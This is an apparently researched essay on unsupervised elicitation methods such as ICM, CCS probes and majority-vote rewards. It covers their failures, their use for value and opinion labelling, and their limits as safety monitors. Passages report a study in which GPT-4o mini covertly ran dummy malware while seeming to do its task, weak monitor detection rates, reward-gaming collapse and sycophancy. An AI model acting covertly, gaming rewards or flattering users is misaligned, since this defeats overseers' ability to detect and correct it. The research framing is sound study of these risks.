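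A gain after training without human labels doesn't prove that the model's own labels were informative. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with about 27 for rewards based on majority votes and 29 for rewards based on known answers. Random rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. The Qwen model improved partly because it is better at maths when it writes its reasoning as code, and training made it do so more often even when the rewards were meaningless.

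Memorization is another concern, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each problem's text, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement.

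Given these findings, researchers need to repeat label-free training with random labels to see how much of the gain remains, although the findings don't show that every such gain is false. Neither codelion's experiment nor Liu's includes this control, and both trained Qwen models and tested them on MATH-500. Codelion's improvement of 14 problems could easily come from the training itself, whatever the labels were. This problem affects Liu's comparison of three targets less, because all three would share any benefit that doesn't depend on the labels. However, that shared benefit would make a poor target look almost as good as the known answers.

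Prasad and colleagues' results are more convincing in this respect. They used pretrained Llama models for maths because they suspected that the instruction-tuned version had already been trained on the benchmarks' answers. Their experiment with different vote thresholds is also a partial control. Accuracy rose by one point when the pairs were only slightly better than random, and by about three when the pairs were more accurate.

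Contamination could affect the original ICM experiments as well, since GSM8K and TruthfulQA have been public for years. Wen and colleagues checked that the labels hadn't leaked into their training data, but the benchmarks could still have been in Llama's pretraining data. Contamination would also help a model trained on golden labels, so it doesn't explain ICM's results by itself. It could still make a tie between the two more likely, because a model that has already memorized the answers has little to learn from either set of labels.

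### Answer keys are not human preferences

The supervised results from Prasad and colleagues and from Liu all rely on known answers. Neither study collected human preferences between solutions, so neither can show that self-made labels beat human preference labels at teaching a model to solve problems. The closest substitute for those preferences is the reward model ArmoRM, which did much worse than voting on GSM8K and ZebraLogic. But others had trained ArmoRM on different data, including step-by-step human annotations of MATH solutions. Fresh human judgements of Llama's own solutions might have done better.

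Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the one trained on human labels scored higher on maths and code than the one trained on self-made labels. But a reward model scored the answers, so it is unclear whether the human labels made the assistant better at maths and code or only better at writing answers that the reward model rates highly.

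## Judgements about values, and the human input still needed

Preference labels also teach a model what people value. When a contractor prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one, there may be no fact that makes the choice correct, and people in another country or political party might choose differently. Researchers have used ICM for such judgements, mostly by turning them into questions that have an answer key, such as how most people in a country answered a survey question.

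### Inferring a group's answers

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, the June 2026 study that runs ICM from several random seeds, tests whether ICM can work out a group's values without asking its members. The researchers turn survey questions into claims about how most people in a group would answer, such as the claim that most people in Brazil would answer "Should" when asked whether women should have equal rights with men. ICM labels these claims using a pretrained model. The labelled claims then serve as examples in a prompt for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which judges new claims about the same group without further fine-tuning.

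The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One dataset came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 international survey questions introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The ICM researchers used 180 of these questions, covering 13 countries. OpinionQA also contains survey questions, but covers Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States. Persona-Tailoring consists of pairs of chatbot responses, compared from the point of view of one of four types of user, such as someone who wants short, factual answers or someone who wants empathy.

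| Dataset | ICM's labels as examples | Golden labels as examples |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |

These results are ties. Across four folds of the data, the gap between the two kinds of label on GlobalOpinionQA ranged from 2.6 points in ICM's favour to 2.2 points against it. The thesis *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which has the same OpinionQA results, reports 77.4% and 78.0% for Persona-Tailoring, also a tie.

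The gain over a prompt without examples was larger, at about 8 points on GlobalOpinionQA and 12 on OpinionQA. On GlobalOpinionQA, examples with random labels gave 61.4%, compared with 63.9% for no examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example had been nearly as good as golden labels, because it only had to show what the task was. On the opinion questions, the examples also have to provide information about the group, so their labels matter.

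A fourth dataset, OvertonBench, uses open-ended answers, which are rated from 0 to 5 on how well they represent a group's views. ICM's examples raised the score from 2.80 to 3.88 for Republicans, from 3.82 to 4.18 for Independents, and from 4.75 to 4.80 for Democrats, whose views the model already represented well.

### Coherent and incoherent labels with the same accuracy

ICM's labels ranged in accuracy from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany, yet they worked as well as golden labels. To find out why, the researchers made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, much as Wen and colleagues had done on ordinary benchmarks. The less coherent labels did about eight points worse on the two surveys.

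The size of this effect is uncertain. On GlobalOpinionQA, the less coherent labels average 67.0% across the separate folds, only 4.7 points below ICM, and one fold showed no gap. The direction is much clearer, since the less coherent labels did worse in 23 of 24 cases across six models and four datasets.

The researchers conclude that coherence among the labels matters more than the accuracy of each one. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the idea in moral philosophy that people justify their views by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. But like Wen and colleagues' control, this experiment held accuracy fixed, so it can't show which matters more. Labels for Germany are presumably coherent too, but they would be a poor guide to Pakistan.

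The tie with golden labels also has a less philosophical explanation. A survey question that splits a country 51 to 49 gets the same kind of label as one that splits it 95 to 5. The narrow result is weak evidence of the country's general outlook and may even conflict with it. ICM's labels are more likely to follow the outlook the model associates with the country, which a model can more easily extend to new questions.

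### Where the method failed

ICM's examples did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contains too little about some populations, especially those with less presence on the internet.

The method also needs a capable enough model. On GlobalOpinionQA and OvertonBench, OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of the six models, did no better with ICM's examples than with none. On OpinionQA, it stayed close to chance whichever examples it was given. Size doesn't fully explain this, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with ICM's labels than with golden labels on Persona-Tailoring.

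### Asking people where the model is least certain

The researchers propose asking people a few well-chosen questions. ICM first labels every claim. The algorithm then finds the labels that are hardest to predict from the rest, a person supplies the correct ones, and ICM runs again with those labels fixed. They tested this on the three countries with the lowest accuracy, using one human label per fold, or four per country, and compared it with choosing questions at random and with active learning, which here means choosing the questions the prompted model is least confident about.

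| Country | Questions ICM is least certain about | Active learning | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

Nigeria has the largest reported improvement, at 33%. The researchers describe it as a jump of more than thirty points from a baseline of roughly 50%, but these figures are inconsistent. A 33-point rise to 70% would have started at 37%. If the 33% is instead a relative rise, accuracy started at about 53%, and four correct answers to randomly chosen questions lowered it by about 11 points, which would suggest that the search is quite unstable.

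The experiment used a single random seed, and the label accuracies suggest only about 100 claims per country, so the four-point lead over active learning for Britain could easily be due to chance. Choosing the worst countries also made improvement more likely, since some of them probably did badly because of an unlucky search. But that choice can't explain why ICM's own selection of questions came out ahead in all three countries, so the idea deserves a larger test.

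Britain's low score in the table is puzzling. English-language text about Britain is plentiful, so a shortage of pretraining data can't be the reason. When the researchers added the human labels, accuracy rose but the coherence score fell, so the most coherent labelling for these countries was not the most accurate one.

Four labels may cost more to collect than they appear to. The correct label is the majority's answer, and one Nigerian can give only one opinion, so someone would have to run a small poll for each question. Four polls are still far cheaper than a hundred. If the labels are about a single user's preferences, that user can provide them.

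### Moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label actions and arguments as right or wrong, with pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Their main dataset was the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate. Models fine-tuned on those labels were slightly more accurate than the labels, and three of the four did slightly better than when fine-tuned on human labels.

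That last comparison changes both the labels and the starting model. Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on ICM's labels, but commercial chat models on the human labels. Chat models have already had a lot of training that may help or hinder further tuning. A fair comparison of the labels would require training the same pretrained model on each set.

The experiments also used 1,024 examples from each of four categories of ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. On commonsense morality, the smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% with a zero-shot prompt to 86% with ICM, and Mistral's rose from 67% to 96%. On justice and deontology (the ethics of duties), the smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80%. Fine-tuning on human labels gave higher accuracy than ICM's own labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed most of the gap.

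The utilitarian category improved least, from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama model, 49% to 60% for Mistral, and 76% to 82% for the larger Llama model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. However, in their example, the model must judge whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if a little brother giggles whenever he is caught or if the game tires him out enough for a nap. A model could fail at this simply because the two afternoons are almost equally pleasant.

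People disagree less about the scenarios in ETHICS than about moral questions in ordinary life. The dataset's annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and it excludes scenarios on which they disagreed too much. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM can recover moral judgements that most people in these countries share, but it is much weaker evidence about contested ones.

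### Human rights as a test of bias

The third dataset pairs 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 claims. Pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases on average and chat models in 9.9%, while ICM's labels were wrong in 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret the lower error rate as a reduction in social bias.

The test comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on a moral-judgement model called Delphi. The paper assumes that every group should have every right and counts any disagreement as bias. This makes sense for claims about what should be the case, but the test also has a version about the world as it is. One claim in that version is that people from a certain country have the right to leave it. A model that rejects this claim for North Korea may be describing the country's laws correctly, but the test still counts its answer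 as bias.

The version about what should be the case has a different weakness, because every correct answer is "True", including for claims that people should not be tortured. If ICM's search collapsed and labelled everything "True", it would get a perfect score. The other version contains seven statements that should be labelled "False", so labelling everything "True" would give an error rate of 18% there. A fall in the error rate could mean that a model has become fairer or more inclined to agree. Delphi, which learned from human judgements, failed in only 1.3% of cases, but it was a different model and the test conditions may not match.

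### Does a majority answer represent a group?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of pluralistic model in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can answer from a chosen perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as the population does. ICM's survey experiments test steering, and they represent each group only by its majority answer.

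Scoring a model by how often it matches the majority leaves out a lot of disagreement. Suppose a country splits 55 to 45 on each of ten unrelated questions. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%, but only about one person in 400 agrees with all ten answers.

Durmus and colleagues avoided this in GlobalOpinionQA by comparing a model's probabilities for all the answers with the share of people who chose each one. When they asked a chat model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable". No answer had a majority, so any claim that a majority of Russians would give a particular answer is false if taken literally.

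More recent models have similar problems. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six models answer survey questions as Korean citizens with detailed profiles. When one of them, GPT-6 Sol, filled in the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people matched in the same way. The simulations also reproduced the direction of differences between demographic groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that four earlier models gave less varied answers than people did, and notes that this especially harms groups long portrayed as all alike.

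Neither of these studies used ICM, but its objective could make the problem worse. The search favours labels that are easy to predict from one another, as stereotyped views are, but real majorities can hold combinations of views that fit no familiar pattern. Researchers could test for this by giving ICM claims about proportions, such as that at least 40% of Russians find something acceptable. These claims would still be true or false, but a model would have to know how divided a group is to label them correctly.

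ICM may be able to determine whether most Republicans hold a view, because that is a factual question. But even with a perfect account of the group's opinions, people would still need to decide whether an assistant should act on that view, and for which users.

### What people still provide

ICM removes the human label from each example, but people still make several decisions that affect all the labels. The most important is the task description. For the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues told the model to judge whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". This sentence replaced 5,000 human judgements, which concentrates the risk of misinterpretation. When one contractor misunderstands the instructions, disagreement with the others can reveal the mistake. If the model interprets "harmless" differently than intended, all the labels can reflect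 that interpretation and still be consistent with each other.

Someone must also write the consistency rules. This is easy for a comparison and its mirror image, but the TruthfulQA rule shows that a rule can accidentally reveal the correct answers. Rules for opinions are harder to write. The pluralism researchers left out survey questions with five-point scales because it was unclear whether "agree" and "strongly agree" should count as the same answer. This removed questions about how strongly people feel, which is a large part of how people's values differ.

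The choice of data also matters, because ICM searches for a concept that fits the examples it gets. For Persona-Tailoring, the researchers defined four types of user with lists of keywords, so that phrases like "no fluff" in a description marked someone who wanted direct answers. Different lists would have defined these types differently. People also choose the prompts an assistant trains on, which determine which conflicts between values come up.

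For broader values, Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles for the model's behaviour. ICM would label which of two responses better follows a principle, and training would then proceed as it did for the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They haven't tested this with a full constitution.

Written principles may not be enough to change whose values a model reflects. Durmus and colleagues studied a chat model that had been through constitutional training. Some of its principles were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its default answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The study didn't isolate the effect of the principles, so the answers might have been more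 one-sided without them.

Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended. Asking people about the labels ICM is least certain of would help with ambiguous cases but miss any principle the model confidently misreads. Checkers also need to review a random sample of confident labels, as well as cases where two principles conflict. Wen and colleagues suggest scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is hard to judge, for example by pointing out flaws. Checking values is in one way easier than checking a long proof, because the people who wrote a principle know what they meant by it. But they still have to understand a response and its likely effects to tell whether it follows the principle.

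## When the most coherent labelling answers a different question

A set of labels can fit together well and still express the wrong concept. To test this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who happens to love poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun", and labelled that poem as the better one. The task description asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

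They designed the task to be impossible, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. They describe the preference as not salient, meaning that the model doesn't readily use it when making predictions. A person labelling the pairs by hand would have conveyed it easily.

The sun labels would still be coherent. Like labels that follow the words "Banana" and "Shed", they might even score higher than labels based on the quality of the poems. But ICM's search is unlikely to find them, because it follows the model's own tendencies. Even if the search settled on the word "sun", labels following the rule "the poem without the sun is better" would be about as easy to predict as labels following the opposite rule.

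A simple solution in this case is to ask the model which poem mentions the sun. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their forum announcement that ICM alone gives only limited control over the resulting model's behaviour.

It is more worrying if the labels follow a different concept even when the description names the right one. The commenter on the announcement who was replicating ICM also had it label a set of everyday dilemmas and asked the model to explain its choices. They compared the result to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most. This is only an anecdote, but if the comparison is right, ICM may find the most prominent difference between examples, whatever concept the prompt describes.

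### A stress test that leaves out ICM

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on related methods. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because no feature is more salient than the truth, about half of the claims are correct, and every claim has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

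They did not test ICM or any method that uses fine-tuning. The closest method they tested was bootstrapping. Most of the others were linear probes, including CCS and a PCA probe. The PCA probe uses the direction in which the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of a claim differ most.

Another probe learned from labelled data on an easier task, judging statements that one number is larger than another. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. They hope the direction that separates true from false number comparisons also separates true from false claims on harder topics.

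Canavan and colleagues gave the unsupervised probes some help that real users wouldn't have. They used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", so the probes' failures can't be due to reading the scale backwards. They also took activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems.

### Distracting features

In the first tests, they gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was more correct. They then added a feature to the prompt or to one of the solutions, chosen at random so that it carried no information about which solution was correct.

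| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

A 10-point drop in accuracy can mean that the professor decides a large share of the labels. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time without the professor. If it then adopts the professor's answer on a third of the problems, where that answer is right half the time, its accuracy falls to 70%.

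Believing the professor is a reasonable mistake, however. In most of the text a model has read, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is probably right, and only the researchers knew that this professor's answers were random. A model trained on correct labels could learn that the professor is unreliable, but a model that makes its own labels can learn this only if it trusts its own arithmetic more than the professor's answers. The same mistake could happen in real tasks whenever respected sources share an error.

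The results on the next dataset, LIAR, are harder to excuse in this way. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method agreed more with the political labels, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

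A small model may not know whether an obscure claim about a state budget is true, but it can often recognize a statement's politics from the wording. Ignorance alone would produce labels unrelated to either truth or politics. Here, the methods labelled statements by their politics, although the question in the prompt was whether they were true.

Canavan and colleagues found something similar with comments from news sites. When they asked which comments were sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping is the method most like ICM, so this is weak evidence in ICM's favour, but bootstrapping's predictions did follow political leaning on LIAR.

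ICM's own safeguards probably wouldn't prevent these failures, though this hasn't been tested. Its consistency rule for comparisons requires the verdict to flip when the two solutions swap places, but labels based on which solution the professor agrees with would also pass. The statements in LIAR are mostly about unrelated matters, so there may be few consistency rules to apply. Mutual predictability could make things worse, because political leaning is easy to infer from examples.

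### Data in which almost everything is safe

Many safety applications involve looking for something rare. If a company wants to find the few malicious programs among thousands written by an AI system, nearly all of its unlabelled examples will be harmless. This is a particular problem for CCS and similar probes, because they subtract the average activation of each group of statements. If every example is harmless, the average also includes whatever marks an example as harmless, and subtracting it may remove the information the probe is meant to find.

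To test this, Canavan and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini operated a computer by typing commands. In some runs it tried to do an ordinary task, and in others it tried to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. They extracted sequences of ten commands and varied the share of safe sequences in the training data.

They measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading for rare threats, because a program that calls everything safe is 99% accurate when 99% of the data is safe, even though its AUROC is only 0.5.

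When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its training data contained no commands, so the lack of malicious examples couldn't affect it. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when half of the training data was malicious.

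Even 0.87 would be a weak result for a security monitor. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and the company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of safe sequences. An AUROC of 0.87 then means catching about 23% of the malicious ones, and an AUROC of 0.75 means catching about 9%. (These figures are illustrative, since real scores may be distributed differently.)

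The imbalance explains only part of the poor performance. In their LessWrong post, Canavan and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did badly on these commands even when half of the training examples were malicious, because of distracting features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that detects length would be almost useless for telling them apart.

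A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could also get some of the rankings right by recognizing the weaker model's style. It is unclear how much this affected the scores.

On GSM8K, imbalance had a less predictable effect. CCS and PCA probes did at least about as well when every solution in the training data was incorrect as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was correct. Subtracting the average should cause problems in both cases, so it can't be the full explanation. Incorrect solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would give the probe something to learn from. Unfortunately, real monitoring is more like the all-correct case, because most examples are fine.

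### Questions without a right answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

Canavan and colleagues measured this by comparing how widely the scores spread. If $G$ is the set of scores for maths solutions, $P$ the set for political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages, the relative confidence on maths is

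$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of all the scores, with both kinds of claim weighted equally. The result is close to 1 if the political scores cluster tightly around the middle of the maths scores, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution. For example, if the maths scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 1, and their averages are equal, relative confidence is 0.8.

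Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. With equal averages, a score below 0.6 means that the political scores had a standard deviation at least 82% as large as the maths scores did. The methods were therefore about as confident on political norms as on arithmetic.

CCS scored low because it mostly learned to tell maths from politics, a failure that the artificial mixture makes likely. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but scored low because it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The second failure is more troubling, because bootstrapping confidently treated a political outlook as fact.

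Methods that produce only "True" and "False" labels cannot mark a claim as undecidable. Canavan and colleagues gave their supervised comparisons this option by labelling political claims "indeterminate" in few-shot prompts and giving them a target of 0.5 when training probes. This approach requires someone to know in advance which claims to treat this way. ICM has no third label either, so if a dataset mixed political claims with decidable ones, ICM would have to label each political claim true or false.

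### Two attempted remedies

One remedy is to use many probes instead of one, because truth may be one of the less salient features. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In the fully unsupervised version, each probe labels the training data and joins the ensemble with a weight of 1 if its labels match the current ensemble's on more than half of the examples. Otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its labels. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but the ensemble then tends to follow whichever feature the probes have in common.

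The other remedy adds labelled data from an easier task. The researchers trained some probes jointly on the CCS loss for the hard task and on labelled number comparisons. They also combined the two remedies by weighting each probe in an ensemble according to its AUROC on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

Each remedy helped in some places, but the best choice differed from task to task:

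| Task | Result for most methods | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether political statements are factual | Followed political leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Finding sexually explicit comments | Followed toxicity about as much or more | Bootstrapping |
| Spotting malicious commands, with 99% or 100% safe training data | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Probe trained only on easy data, with the larger model |
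| Giving political norms intermediate scores | About as confident as on maths | Only methods with labels for this purpose |

On the malicious commands, combining easy labels with the unlabelled data worked worse than using the easy labels alone. An ensemble of PCA probes weighted by the easy task ranked the maths solutions poorly when political claims were mixed in. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes in an ensemble, but this made the results with the professor worse. Using an existing method to remove distracting features from activations hardly changed those results.

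They also suggest correcting unbalanced data by labelling the examples roughly with a zero-shot prompt, then resampling them to get a more even mixture. This could easily fail because the rough labels might track a distracting feature, as in the other tests.

### Why nobody would notice

The researchers could detect all these failures because they had answer keys. They could see that the labels for LIAR matched political leaning better than factual correctness, and identify the remedy that helped. Without a key, the same labels would look confident and orderly, and their coherence wouldn't reveal the problem.

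Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the detector's labels tracked how polite a system's messages were, it would miss polite lawbreakers, and the lack of alarms would look like good news. People might discover the failure only after serious damage.

Without an answer key, people can still check whether the labels correlate with features they suspect, such as length, politics or agreement with an authority. But this check misses features they haven't thought of, and the researchers are most concerned about features that humans can't detect.

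A few known answers would help much more. Suppose someone fact-checks 30 randomly chosen claims, half of them true. A labelling that is 80% accurate will get about 24 of these right, while one unrelated to the truth will do that well only about once in 1,400 tries. For a dataset like LIAR, an afternoon of fact-checking might expose the mistake. On tasks beyond human ability, however, the claims with known answers are usually the easy ones, and the labels could be right on those and wrong on the rest.

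Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that have the same problems as the intended application. They acknowledge that passing such tests wouldn't guarantee success, because real tasks could have other, unanticipated problems. For example, their datasets don't cover AI systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit what they know.

### Human labels have biases too

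A defender of self-made labels can reply that human labels also measure the wrong thing, because people's choices only partly reflect which response is better. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, lists several known biases, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and responses with a good beginning. It also notes that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully.

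Comparing several people's labels doesn't always expose such biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators often work under the same conditions, which can push all their judgements in the same direction. Their labels, like a model's, can then be coherent but mistaken, and the usual quality checks don't detect the problem because the annotators agree with one another.

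The best-known example is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users or flatter them. The evidence is mixed on whether it is a strong argument against human labels. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some forms of sycophancy can grow stronger after training on human preferences, but most of the evidence is observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Many pairs were tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

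Replacing people with a model doesn't necessarily remove this bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models used as judges favoured sycophantic responses around 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Such judges have usually been trained on human feedback, so they may be exaggerating a human bias. ICM starts from a pretrained model, which hasn't had that training, but was still trained on a great deal of text in which people agree with each other.

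The most direct evidence for the defence is ICM's low error rate in the human rights test by Alizadeh and colleagues, although that test also rewards a tendency to answer "True". The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, categories that include groups for whom bias is a serious concern.

The defence is strongest when human labels are nearly worthless, as in the task of guessing a blogger's gender. In most other cases, human labels have an advantage even when they are inaccurate, because they contain information about which question someone wanted answered. An annotator who is bad at checking facts will make many errors but is at least trying to check facts. LIAR's answer key consists of human fact-checkers' ratings, which don't correlate with political leaning in this dataset. That may be partly due to how the statements were chosen, and fact-checkers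 have time and sources that crowd workers lack. Still, the fact-checkers separated truth from politics on the same statements where most of the unsupervised methods did not.

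## When training on self-made signals reinforces errors

In the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, the labels followed the wrong feature. Training can also go wrong when the initial labels are reasonable, if the training signal comes from the model itself. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can increase its reward by agreeing more often, whether or not its answers improve.

Most of the evidence concerns majority-vote rewards, which are recomputed from the model's new answers throughout training. ICM usually fixes its labels before tuning, so the tuned model can't change its own target. The variant that splits the data into folds does have a feedback loop, because each round's model labels the data for the next. A similar loop preceded the collapse with 30,000 examples. Even with fixed labels, errors can follow a shared rule, and the trained model can learn to exploit the reward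 model.

### A wrong answer that starts ahead

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give a proposition about training on a single question. If the reward is 1 for the model's most common answer and 0 for every other, training pushes the probability of the answer that was most common at the start towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

They assume that each answer has its own adjustable score (a logit), that the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible, and that random sampling plays no role. One update then changes the score of answer $y$ by

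$$\Delta z_y = \eta\, p_y\,(r_y - \bar r)$$

Here $p_y$ is the answer's current probability, $r_y$ its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward and $\eta$ the step size.

Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one at 35% and another wrong one at 25%. The average reward is 0.4. With a step size of 1, the leader's score rises by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the right answer's falls by 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and the third answer's falls by 0.10. Converting the scores back into probabilities and repeating the update gives:

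| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 5 | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The average reward more than doubles while accuracy on the question falls from 35% to 5%. The probability of the right answer also falls faster than that of the third answer, because the model gives the right answer more often and training therefore penalizes it more often.

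Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could earn a full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer, such as "0", to every maths problem.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a collapse of this kind. They trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems with majority-vote rewards. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems, improved at first, then collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Rewarding models for confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every setting.

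The reward can also diverge from accuracy without a collapse. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes, the average reward went from 9 percentage points above accuracy to 15 points above it. In a parallel run on known answers, the same gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. The extra reward in the majority-vote run came from questions on which the majority was wrong.

### Chance can decide which answer wins

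The proposition assumes that the model's most probable answer wins every vote, but real votes use a limited number of samples. With 64 samples and the starting probabilities above, the right answer would get more votes than the leading wrong one about 30% of the time. A few such votes early in training could make the right answer permanently more probable than the wrong one.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how likely this is. The gap between the two leading answers grows by itself once it is large enough, so only the random votes near the start matter much. For small steps, and if each answer has its own score, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

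$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two scores, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, with early votes counting most.

If we leave out the third answer in the example, the other two start at 53% and 47%, and the gap is ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13. For groups of eight samples, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.49. The runner-up then wins about 20% of the time with a step size of 0.1, and about 3% of the time with a step size of 0.02. Larger steps therefore make the runner-up more likely to win, which helps if the runner-up is right but hurts if the leader is right.

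A neural network's answers share parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely also changes the scores of the others. The answers in third place and below lose most votes, and as their scores fall, they can lower the score of whichever of the top two answers is more closely connected to them. That answer can therefore be likely to lose from the start. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, they had to multiply the step size by 12 to 40 to make the formula fit their results.

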